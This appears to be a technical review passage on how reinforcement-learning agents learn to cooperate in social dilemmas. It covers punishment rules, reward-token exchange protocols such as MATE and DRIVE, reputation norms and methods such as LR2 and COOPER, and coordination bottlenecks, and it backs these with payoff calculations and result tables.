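Learners tend not to punish when they get no net reward for it, so some researchers build punishment in as a fixed rule. The outcome can then be very sensitive to the penalty, as Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. A player gained 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 1.1 for defecting against a cooperator, and lost 0.1 for cooperating with a defector. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours. The punisher lost c for each neighbour it punished, and each punished neighbour lost p.

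Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishers lost little by punishing, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty increased. When they lost 0.4 per punishment, cooperation disappeared at a penalty of 0.62 but reached a high level at 0.63. Below that threshold, allowing punishment reduced cooperation from 47% to almost nothing.

The payoffs help explain why. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1.1 − 0.2p on average, where p is the penalty, and cooperating earns 1, so a penalty above 0.5 removes greed. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −0.1 − 0.2c on average, because the cooperator sometimes loses c by punishing. With c = 0.4, fear therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Increasing the penalty doesn't reduce fear, because defectors never punish. Once the penalty exceeds 0.5, each pair of neighbours plays a stag hunt, so universal cooperation and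 universal defection can both be stable.

Near the threshold, most agents first learned to defect. Whether cooperation then spread depended on a few compact clusters of cooperators surviving. Agents learned to cooperate when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, including themselves, were cooperating, so a surviving cluster could grow at its edges until it filled the grid. Some populations with identical settings ended up at opposite extremes.

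Zhao and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1, gradually raised the cost of punishing, and then lowered it again. At some costs, the level of cooperation depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. So if a badly chosen rule causes cooperation to collapse, restoring the old settings may not bring it back.

### Punishing only when it works

Agents that punish by a fixed rule can waste a lot of reward on defectors that never change. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called APC that is designed to avoid this. The agents learn how to play, but a formula determines when and how heavily they punish.

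1. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. The network gives every action a probability, and training shifts probability towards the actions that reduce the observing agent's reward. The agent then freezes the network.
2. When the other agent acts, the observer looks up the probability of that action. The action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
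3. The observer scales the penalty by dividing that probability by the highest probability of any action.
4. The observer decides whether to punish at all. It starts by punishing every defection and counts how often the other agent defects in successive periods. If defection stays common and doesn't fall, it treats the punishment in that period as ineffective. Its chance of punishing is 1 minus the share of ineffective periods, so it drops to 70% if three periods in ten were ineffective.

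Suppose the other agent has four actions, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two count as defection because their probabilities are above 0.25. The action at 0.6 receives the full penalty, and the one at 0.3 receives half. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the trained agents gave a weight of 1 to contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 to two small contributions, and 0 to contributing in full.

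Tang and colleagues first calculated how large the penalty had to be in a public goods game with five agents, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6, so it loses 0.4. If all four other agents punish a defector, contributing becomes the better choice when each penalty is above 0.1. The amount an agent loses by punishing others doesn't affect this threshold, because it loses that amount whether or not it contributes.

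In training, a penalty of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when the cost of punishing was at most 0.4. With a penalty of 0.3 or more, agents cooperated fully at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

The researchers also trained agents in four larger games. One was a version of the Coin Game. In a snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gave all four agents a reward of 6, but the agent that cleared it lost 4. In a stag hunt, agents could hunt hares alone or earn more by hunting a stag with at least one other agent. In a foraging game with 12 agents, some agents could pick valuable forbidden berries, which permanently reduced the value of everyone else's berries. The table gives the group's reward with the full method and with one part removed.

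| Game | APC | Punishes every defection | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin Game** | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| **Snowdrift** | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| **Stag hunt** | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| **Foraging** | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Recognising defection is essential. Adapting the punishment matters little when the other agents can learn, because they soon stop defecting and there is little left to punish. It helps against scripted agents that always defect, because an APC agent gradually stops punishing them, while an agent that doesn't adapt keeps losing reward by punishing.

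APC did better than the alternatives, including ordinary independent learners that had punishment as an extra action but mostly failed to use it well. Rewarding agents for punishing others sometimes backfired. With one method, agents in the Coin Game punished every action and never learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi avoided this by rewarding agents only for punishing defectors, but their environment could identify defectors perfectly.

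APC's scores in the table leave out the rewards lost to punishment, though these losses should be small once defection is rare. The method sidesteps the second-order free-rider problem because its agents cannot learn to leave punishing to others. But a developer could remove the formula from one agent, avoid the losses from punishing, and still benefit when the others punish. An agent's network also identifies what hurts that agent, which isn't always defection. In a competitive market, for example, the agent might punish a rival for offering a better price.

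### Rewarding instead of punishing

Agents can also reward each other for cooperating. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that punishment lowers both agents' payoffs, whereas a reward increases total welfare if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. But rewards have to continue for as long as agents cooperate, while a threat of punishment reduces payoffs only slightly once it works.

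*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) combines reward and punishment in a protocol called MATE. After each step, an agent checks whether its reward plus the future value it now expects is at least as high as the value it expected before. If so, it rewards each neighbour with a token worth x. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward, makes the same check, and replies with x if the check passes or −x if it fails. Each agent then adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its reward, so one reply of −x is enough to penalise it.

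*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) calculates how exchanging tokens worth x changes the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators reward each other and gain 2x each. A lone defector sends a token to its partner, which keeps it and replies with −x, so the defector loses x and the cooperator gains x. Two defectors exchange nothing. With the standard payoffs, an agent whose partner cooperates earns 3 + 2x by cooperating and 5 − x by defecting, so a token above 2/3 removes greed. Removing fear takes a token above 1, because a lone cooperator earns x and could have earned 1 by defecting.

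Agents with MATE learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while those that could only give each other gifts ended up defecting. MATE also did better than the other methods in a four-agent Coin Game and in Harvest, an apple-picking game, with 12 agents. Under the other methods, the Harvest agents first learned to share the apples but later became more aggressive. With only six agents in Harvest, MATE had little advantage over independent learning, probably because there was less competition for apples. MATE also depended on agents looking ahead, since they defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they judged their situation by immediate reward alone.

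MATE's protocol tolerates some failures. When one agent ignored it, cooperation fell in the four-agent Coin Game but not in the 12-agent Harvest. Even when each step of the message exchange failed 80% of the time, MATE agents cooperated more than independent learners on most measures.

The size of the token is harder to get right. Of the five sizes tested in the four-agent Coin Game, from 0.25 to 4, only a token of 1 worked really well. With larger tokens, one agent often rewarded the others for staying away and took the coins for itself. In Harvest, tokens of 4 made thanking each other more rewarding than picking apples. This can happen because the protocol creates each token's reward instead of taking it from the sender, so a group can gain reward by exchanging thanks without doing useful work. If the tokens stood for real money, somebody would have to supply it.

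### When the rewards change

A fixed token may become too small if payoffs change. If every payoff in the standard matrix is multiplied by ten, greed and fear also grow tenfold, and the token has to exceed 10. Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a successor to MATE in which agents exchange information about their rewards instead of fixed tokens.

An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its current reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward and sends back the difference. If a defector earns 5 and its partner has been earning 0, the difference is −5. The defector adds −5 to its reward, leaving it with 0, and the partner subtracts −5 from its own, leaving it with 5. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference settles at zero and their rewards don't change.

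The exchange thus swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator. An agent facing a cooperator receives 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, while an agent facing a defector receives 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other agent does, and it remains so if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. In the two-agent game, the exchange leaves the total reward unchanged because one agent gains exactly what the other loses.

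Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE and MATE over 20 training runs per setting. With stable rewards, the two protocols performed about equally well in the Coin Game and Harvest. The researchers then made rewards grow steadily, decay, jump in steps or oscillate during training. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE agents, whose token was fixed at 1, kept cooperating only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In the other settings, their cooperation fell substantially, sometimes below the level of independent learners.

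However, DRIVE relies on defectors to report their own rewards. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a defector that sends no message keeps its 5 and leaves its partner with 0, but they argue that it gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a silent agent loses no such benefits. It earns the same as before when both agents cooperate, and it still collects compensation when a partner that follows the protocol exploits it. A developer who cared only about their own agent would have good reason to keep it silent.

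## Building a reputation system for learning agents

An agent gives up some of its own reward to punish a defector, but it usually loses nothing by refusing to cooperate with one. A reputation system therefore lets agents withhold cooperation from partners with a bad record, including partners they have never met. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, and it matters most in large populations, where the same two agents rarely meet twice.

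The designer of a reputation system has to decide what agents observe, how their actions determine their reputations, who assigns those reputations, and how reputations affect learning.

### What agents can see

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishment experiments, every agent could see an accurate score for every other agent. Leung, Turrini and colleagues showed in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026) that agents can learn to cooperate with far less information. In every round, each of 30 Q-learners picked a partner, which could not refuse, and the pair played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew of for every other agent, and used this memory both to choose partners and to decide whether to cooperate.

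When agents knew only what others had done to them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. This rose to just over 40% when both agents in a pair, not only the one that chose its partner, used the encounter to learn about choosing partners. When one randomly chosen agent also watched each game, mutual cooperation passed 90% after about 17,000 episodes.

An observer sees two actions, so each agent learned about two extra actions per round on average. This information led agents to choose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode. Agents with only their own experience kept returning to familiar partners and chose an average of 1.5. With observers, tit-for-tat agents, which copy their partner's last known action, found more cooperators to play with. As tit-for-tat agents spread, defecting earned less reward.

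With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer to each game brought it back above 90%. When agents explored more, acting at random 5% of the time instead of 1%, mutual cooperation stayed below 80% because more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally and defectors could exploit them.

### From an action to a reputation

A social norm is the rule that assigns an agent a good or bad reputation based on its observed action. The simplest norms depend only on the action. Others also depend on the partner's reputation, so they need a table with four entries. Each column below is one norm.

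| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated with a good partner** | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| **Cooperated with a bad partner** | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| **Defected against a good partner** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Defected against a bad partner** | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under image scoring, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. Under stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with a partner who has a good reputation or defecting against a partner who has a bad one. The two norms assign opposite reputations whenever the partner has a bad reputation.

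Suppose agent 1, which has a good reputation, meets agent 2, a known defector that will defect again. In the next round, agent 1 cooperates with agent 3, which also has a good reputation and cooperates only with partners that have one. Agent 1 then earns 3 if its own reputation is still good and 0 otherwise. With the standard matrix and a discount factor of 0.8, its reward over the two rounds is as follows.

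| Agent 1's choice | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses agent 2** | 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 |
| **Helps agent 2** | 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0 |

Image scoring therefore rewards agent 1 for helping a known defector. If agent 1 refuses, it gets a bad reputation, and agent 3 then gets one too for refusing agent 1. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes image scoring unstable in models where strategies evolve. Unconditional cooperators spread through the population, and defectors then exploit them.

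The rule for assigning reputations can determine whether learning agents cooperate. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) trained 500 Q-learners that met at random for one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and could see their own and their partner's reputation. Under stern judging or simple standing, the population learned to cooperate with partners who had good reputations and defect against those with bad ones. Under image scoring or shunning, it collapsed into mutual defection.

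Both successful norms had a tipping point, because a good reputation benefits an agent only if enough others treat good and bad partners differently. Below that point, defection competes with discrimination. Stern judging needed fewer discriminating agents to reach it than simple standing did. The details of the Q-learning update also affected whether agents reached it, which may help explain why these results are more encouraging than those of a 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which learners ignored a good norm.

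### Who judges, and what the judgement changes

In Chiva Gil's experiment, a central system assigns all reputations, so agents never disagree about who is good. A central agent could also learn which norm to apply. If agents judge privately, disagreements can undermine a norm like stern judging, because an agent that refuses a partner it considers bad will look like a defector to anyone who considers that partner good.

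Designers can let agents observe reputations, let them choose partners by reputation, or make their rewards depend on reputation. The first two don't change the agent's reward, so they can work for agents from different developers, but each agent has to learn from experience that a good reputation is worth having. Changing the reward removes the need to learn this, but developers have to build the change into their agents, as with inequity aversion, unless an authority pays and fines agents according to their reputations.

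In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reputation changes the agents' reward, although the paper describes it as information that shapes learning. Each of 10,000 Q-learners on a grid receives a mixture of its own payoff and the average payoff of its four neighbours. The neighbours' average reputation sets the proportions, and if all four have perfect reputations, the agent's own payoff doesn't count. The population cooperated fully while the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator was at most 0.42, on a scale where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. Beyond that, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At 0.47, runs with identical settings ended in either about 80% cooperation or complete defection.

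### LR2: agents that learn to judge

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to do without a fixed norm. In their method, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), every agent has two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, and the other gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores it receives, so old judgements gradually fade. Training then uses a rescaled reward:

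reward = payoff × (β + (1 − β) × P)

Each of 400 agents on a grid played its four neighbours and had to choose the same action towards all of them. Two agents who cooperated with each other received 1 each, and two who defected received 0. When only one defected, the defector received T and the cooperator received S.

With T = 1.3, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 5.2 a round, and a cooperator in the same position earns 4. If β is 0.6, a defector with a reputation of 0 keeps 60% of its payoff, or 3.12, while a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 keeps 90%, or 3.6, so cooperating becomes the better choice. These reputations are close to those seen by the end of training, when defectors averaged below 0.1 and cooperators still averaged about 0.75 at T = 1.37.

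Agents also learn how to score their neighbours, because an agent benefits if its scores push its neighbours to cooperate with it. The agents first update how they play, using the rescaled rewards, and then play again. Each agent then adjusts its scoring by comparing its new payoff from each neighbour with its average across neighbours. (The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the working version presumably treats each neighbour separately.) Agents also receive a small penalty for disagreeing with others who score the same neighbour. A weight of 0.2 on this penalty worked best, and at T = 1.37 a weight of 1 was the worst of the six tested.

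Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions and with agents that learned to give and see reputations but kept their ordinary rewards. The table shows how often agents cooperated after training.

| Game | Past actions only | Reputation as information | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 1.1, S = −0.1** | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 1.3, S = −0.3** | 0% | 0% | 98% |
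| **Snowdrift, T = 1.3, S = 0.3** | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| **Stag hunt, T = 0.7, S = −0.3** | 28% | 99% | 100% |

Information alone was enough in three of these games. In the harder Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation depended entirely on changing the reward.

It is less clear that learning to judge adds much. The experiments also included fixed norms in slightly harder versions of the game, with S = −0.33.

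| T | LR2 | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.30** | 82% | 80% | 52% | 0% |
| **1.33** | 55% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| **1.35** | 33% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| **1.37** | 15% | 11% | 37% | 0% |

LR2 barely improved on image scoring, and simple standing did better than both in the two hardest settings. Stern judging failed completely, although it was the best norm in Chiva Gil's experiment. A likely reason is that each agent takes a single action towards all its neighbours, so an agent with both good and bad neighbours cannot help some and refuse others. Under stern judging, it therefore earns some bad marks whatever it does.

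The choice of β mattered far more than the choice of judge. The LR2 figures in this table are for β = 0.6. At T = 1.37, lowering β to 0.5 raised cooperation from 15% to 92%, and at T = 1.30, raising it to 0.7 cut cooperation from 82% to 15%. The reward formula is also in some doubt. Lin and colleagues, who reproduced LR2 as a baseline, report that the published code by default adds four times an agent's reputation to its payoff instead of multiplying. At T = 1.30 and S = −0.33, an agent never gains more than 1.32 a round by defecting, so a bonus of up to 4 would make cooperation easy. Anyone building on LR2 would need to check which formula produced the results.

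The multiplied version has its own flaw. As Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a good reputation magnifies losses as well as gains. With S = −0.33 and β = 0.6, a cooperator among four defectors receives −1.32 if its reputation is perfect but only −0.79 if its reputation is 0. Cooperators often meet defectors early in training, so these larger losses discourage the cooperation that the system is meant to promote.

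### COOPER: learning a norm from the game's own rewards

Song and colleagues propose COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), which leaves the reward unchanged. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every agent, itself included, and no norm says what a high score means. A round has three steps:

1. The agent combines its own scores with those its neighbours in a social network report to it. This is the gossip module.
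2. It plays a randomly chosen partner, using its scores for the partner and for itself to choose an action.
3. It updates its score for the partner on the basis of their last two encounters. This is the interaction module.

The game's reward trains all three steps together. During training, the action network receives the score calculated after the encounter, so that the learning signal also passes back through the two modules that produced the score.

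The main tests used ten agents and a donation game, in which helping a partner costs the helper 0.3 and gives the partner 0.5. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, COOPER agents cooperated 73% of the time. They did better than agents trained with PPO, the standard deep learning method on which COOPER is built, and agents trained with two methods that anticipate how opponents will learn. They also beat LR2, including in a version of the game with a cost of 0.1, which the researchers added because LR2 struggled at 0.3. In the Coin Game, COOPER improved cooperation only moderately.

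Cooperation dropped without the gossip module and never emerged without the interaction module, because gossip then was not based on any direct experience. The starting scores also mattered a great deal. The 73% came from starting every score at 0. Starting them all at −1 gave 56%, and at 1 gave 38%, possibly because scores could then only fall.

Song and colleagues also placed a single COOPER agent among nine scripted agents that cooperated only with partners whose score was above 0.5. Without it, the scripted agents would all have defected. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to pass their threshold. When it was at a hub of the network, the high scores it gave them spread through gossip, and they began to cooperate with each other. This shows that a learner can adapt to an existing norm and help others meet it, though here the norm was built into the scripted agents.

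When all the agents were learning, a much stranger norm emerged. In a fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with those they had just defected against. In a simplified version with two agents, each cooperates if its score for the other is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. Cooperating lowers an agent's score for its partner by 1, and defecting raises it by 1. Both scores start at 0, so both agents cooperate and gain 0.2. The scores then fall to −1, so both agents defect and earn nothing. This returns the scores to 0, and the cycle repeats.

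Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium. An agent that defects in a cooperative round gains 0.5 but loses 0.3 in the next, which leaves it with the same 0.2 as before. However, this assumes that the agent follows the rule again after one defection. If it defected in every round, it would earn 0.5 every second round, because its partner's score for it depends only on the partner's own last action. The score in this simplified version coordinates turn-taking and doesn't record the other agent's conduct. A designer who lets agents invent their own norm should therefore check what the scores track, even if the cooperation rate is high.

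### The reciprocity gradient

An agent gets the benefits of a good reputation late and through other agents. When it helps a partner, the partner rates it, and a third agent later uses that rating to decide how to treat the first. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to find the connection between the help and this later treatment in noisy samples of reward, while Lin and colleagues calculate it.

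Their learner watches the other agents and trains one model of how each of them acts and another of how each of them rates. It then replays a recorded sequence of meetings, with the models standing in for the other agents. Because every step of the replay is a smooth function, the learner can work out how a small change in its own behaviour would change its total reward. For one act of giving, which costs c and brings the recipient b, the shortest chain gives:

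change in reward = −c + b × (effect of giving on the rating) × (effect of the rating on reputation) × (effect of reputation on a later partner's giving)

The last term counts once for every later meeting it affects. Suppose c is 1 and b is 10. If giving raises the rating by 1, which raises reputation by 0.1, and a later partner gives 0.5 more for each unit of reputation, then each later meeting returns 10 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and two such meetings offset c. The full method also accounts for longer chains, in which the learner's ratings of others change how those agents treat each other and, eventually, the learner.

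In these experiments, only one agent learns, and it must adapt to scripted agents with an established reputation system. The main test had two scripted opponents. One always defected, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. To do well, the learner had to discriminate both in whom it helped and in how it rated others. It earned 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation and learned to discriminate in all 20 runs. Agents trained with three standard methods, DPG, DDPG and TD3, earned 69–80%. In every run, they learned to act the same way toward everyone and give everyone the same rating.

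Stern judging was harder to learn. When two opponents used it, the learner first needed 100 episodes of random play to model them well. Even then, it learned to treat good and bad partners differently in only seven of ten runs, and its average payoff was 2.81, compared with a reference of 4.5.

### When information is dishonest, private or late

The four systems make different assumptions about the information that agents receive.

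| System | Is it honest? | Who receives it? | When does it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One observer per game** | Observers always see correctly | The two players and the observer | Right after the game |
| **LR2** | Agents learn to score in their own interest | The agent and its neighbours | Gradually, through a running average |
| **COOPER** | Agents report their scores truthfully | Neighbours in the network, who pass it on | One network link at a time |
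| **Reciprocity gradient** | Scripted opponents rate by a fixed rule | Everyone | Right after the rating |

Honesty is the most fragile of these assumptions. When Song and colleagues let COOPER agents misreport their scores strategically, cooperation fell from 73% to 47%. They suggest, as future work, that agents could learn how much to trust each neighbour. Agents may also learn to rate dishonestly without being designed to deceive. In one test by Lin and colleagues, scripted opponents gave more to agents with higher reputations. The learner found that its best policy was to give everyone the top rating regardless of what they had done, because this made its partners more generous. If every agent did this, ratings would carry no information.

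LR2 can fail even if no agent lies. When Ren and colleagues replaced 10% of the agents with ones that maximized only their payoffs from the game, cooperation at T = 1.30 dropped from 82% to 35%. When they replaced 30%, cooperation disappeared. As with APC's punishment formula, developers have a reason to leave the reputation term out of their own agents.

LR2 also works only when each agent interacts with a few others at a time. At T = 1.30, agents cooperated 97% of the time with three neighbours, 82% with four and 1% with eight. Without a grid, agents that met one or four random opponents per round almost always cooperated, while those that met eight never did. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the loss of local interaction, though having to choose one action for so many partners probably also reduces cooperation.

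For COOPER, the delay in spreading information seems to be the main obstacle to adding more agents. After the same number of training steps, cooperation fell from 73% with ten agents to 40% with 30 and 34% with 60. Longer episodes in the larger networks meant that each pair still met about five times, but information had to travel further. Two agents were on average 1.5 to 1.7 links apart with ten agents and 2.4 to 2.6 with 30.

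The reciprocity gradient needs repeated meetings as well as public ratings. When each agent could help any other agent only once per episode, the learner's payoff in the main test fell from 98% to 80% of the reference. The learner still chose well whom to help, but in every run it ended up giving everyone the same rating, because it had much less to gain from rating them accurately.

Even a short delay before a defector's reputation falls lets it exploit its partners. Lin and colleagues also trained their learner in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma against two opponents that used stern judging. It earned 3.62 per round, more than the 3 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The learner cooperated often enough to keep a usable reputation but occasionally defected against a partner in good standing, earning 5 before its reputation fell. Stern judging makes it worthwhile to refuse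 to cooperate with a defector, but to prevent this exploitation, the expected loss from a bad reputation must also exceed the gain from defecting.

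## When agents fail to coordinate on a good rule

Stern judging supports cooperation only if enough agents act on reputations. If everyone defects regardless of reputation, the first agent to help its reputable partners loses reward and gets no help in return. Agents would earn more reward by cooperating if enough of them changed together, but independent learners change by individual trial and error. This problem, called a coordination bottleneck, can leave learners defecting even under a good rule.

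### How many agents have to cooperate

A stag hunt shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 2 |

If agents pair up at random and a share p of them cooperate, cooperating earns 4p on average. Defecting earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so cooperating is better only if p is above two thirds.

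Untrained agents that choose at random start at p = 0.5, where cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 2.5. They learn to defect, which lowers p and makes cooperating even less attractive. They are unlikely to learn to cooperate later through exploration. If defectors choose at random 10% of the time, they cooperate in about 5% of rounds, and at that level cooperating earns 0.2 and defecting earns 2.05.

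A designer can lower the threshold by insuring agents against cooperating alone. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1.5 changes the average reward for cooperating to 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which exceeds the 2 + p from defecting once p is above one third. Agents that start at random are now past the threshold, because cooperating earns 2.75 and defecting still earns 2.5. But the insurance has to be in place from the start. A lone cooperator still earns less than the 2 it would get by defecting, so a population that has already learned to defect will probably keep defecting.

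Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 4 to 7 would also lower the threshold to one third, but the designer would have to provide the extra 3 every time two agents cooperated. The insurance requires no extra reward once everyone cooperates.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that cooperation is a process of selecting among equilibria. They warn that once a society has tipped into a bad equilibrium, leaving it may be difficult or impossible.

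### The threshold under stern judging

A reputation norm can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose an agent that helps its partner loses c and the partner gains b. Suppose also that a share x of the agents help partners with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, while the rest always defect.

Under stern judging, discriminators always have good reputations. A defector earns a good reputation only by refusing to help a partner with a bad one, who must be another defector. If x is the share of discriminators in the population and g is the share of defectors with good reputations, then g = (1 − x)(1 − g), so g = (1 − x)/(2 − x). The share of the whole population with good reputations is 1/(2 − x).

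A discriminator receives b whenever it meets another discriminator and pays c whenever its partner has a good reputation, so it earns bx − c/(2 − x) on average. A defector receives b only if it has a good reputation and meets a discriminator, so it earns bxg. The difference simplifies to:

advantage of discriminating = (bx − c)/(2 − x)

Discriminating is better when x, the share of agents who discriminate, is above c/b. This threshold is 20% if the benefit is five times the cost, and 10% if it is ten times the cost. Untrained agents start below even these thresholds because they act at random. They help good and bad partners equally often, which gives nobody a reason to want a good reputation.

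### Q-learners that ignored a good norm

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Q-learners would overcome this coordination problem without help. Ten agents met in random pairs for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. A central system assigned reputations by stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and explored 10% of the time, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

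When the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, cooperation reached about 40%. When it was five times the cost, the agents cooperated barely more than they did under a useless norm that gave everyone a bad reputation. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation at that ratio under stern judging.

In models where agents copy the complete strategies of successful agents, the available strategies already include discriminating by reputation. A Q-learner has to learn that policy by estimating the value of each action separately for every combination of reputations, while the other agents are still behaving erratically. It may therefore learn to defect before reputations predict anything useful.

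What each agent can see also matters. The paper describes policies that depend on both agents' reputations, but one passage lists only the partner's reputation as the state. If an agent couldn't see its own reputation, the Q-learning update could not link helping someone now to better treatment later. A replication should therefore include both reputations in the state.

Q-learners can get past the bottleneck under stern judging, however, as those in Chiva Gil's experiment did.

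### Seed agents and introspective rewards

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at the harder ratio of five. They first replaced some learners with seed agents, which always discriminated and never learned. Cooperation jumped once seeds made up 20% of the population, and populations of other sizes needed the same share. That share matches the c/b threshold calculated above, though perhaps partly by luck, because the calculation compares only two policies and leaves out exploration. The learners also learned to discriminate, because under stern judging an agent that helps everyone loses its good reputation.

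The other remedy was an introspective reward, a weighted average of an agent's actual payoff and the payoff it would get by playing against a copy of itself. Against its copy, a cooperator gets b − c and a defector gets nothing. In a one-shot game without reputations, this would make cooperation worthwhile if the weight on the imagined payoff were above c/b, or 0.2 here. Much higher weights worked best in the experiments, though the paper gives the best weight as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another. Its printed formula also appears to have the two weights swapped.

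Introspection gives agents an incentive to cooperate but doesn't determine how they interpret the reputation labels. Some learned to help partners labelled good, and others to help partners labelled bad. Either convention can sustain full cooperation if everyone follows it. Under stern judging, an agent that helps only "bad" partners always gets a bad label itself, so others who follow the same convention will help it. In a population split evenly between the two conventions, each agent would help only those who share its convention, and the cooperation rate would be about 50%.

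Agents need far fewer seeds when they also have introspective rewards, probably because the seeds fix the meaning of the labels. The table shows results at a benefit-to-cost ratio of five, including those for a harder version in which agents assign the reputations themselves.

| Who assigns reputations | Seeds | Introspection | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central system** | None | No | Close to that under a useless norm |
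| **Central system** | 20% | No | Reliably high |
| **Central system** | None | Yes | Up to 75% |
| **Central system** | 5% | Yes | At least 90% |
| **The agents** | None | No | Agents learn to defect |
| **The agents** | 50% | No | 30% among the learners |
| **The agents** | 50% | Yes | 80% |

In the harder version, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter. It received no reward for judging, so it could benefit from informative labels only through how others later treated it. Meanwhile, most agents learned to defect unconditionally, and then the labels no longer affected anyone's behaviour.

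Agents settled on image scoring about 75% of the time when half the population was seeded and agents received introspective rewards, although nobody had imposed the rule. Anastassacos and colleagues call this a stable equilibrium. But image scoring gives an agent a bad reputation for refusing to cooperate with a defector, so the stability may depend on the seeded agents and the introspective rewards.

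Seed agents are cheap if the designer can add them as software to a market or game, but expensive if each one has to be a physical robot. Introspective rewards, like inequity aversion, have to be built in by developers.

### Taking turns with a common signal

Agents can sometimes coordinate using a signal that has nothing to do with their conduct, such as the date. Suppose a fishery can support one boat a day and two agents each fish with probability 0.5. Both go out on a quarter of the days, and neither does on another quarter. If they can see the date, one can fish on even days and the other on odd days, so exactly one boat goes out every day. Without a signal, 64 agents that each fish with probability 1/64 would send out exactly one boat on only 37% of days.

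The result is a correlated equilibrium, in which agents base their actions on a shared signal and none can gain by deviating alone. Drivers obeying a traffic light are an example.

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) tested this idea in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, with up to 64 deep reinforcement learning agents in a simulated fishery. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing and knew only its own past actions and rewards, not the remaining stock or what the other agents did. The catch per unit of effort was proportional to the stock until the stock reached twice its natural level, so halving the stock halved the catch from the same effort.

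The researchers then showed every agent a repeating sequence of arbitrary integers, without changing the rewards or the learning algorithm. With this signal, agents could learn to take turns or let the fish stock recover. The signal raised welfare by 258% on average and widened by 46% the range of conditions in which agents fished sustainably. When fish were scarce, it also made training converge 13% faster on average.

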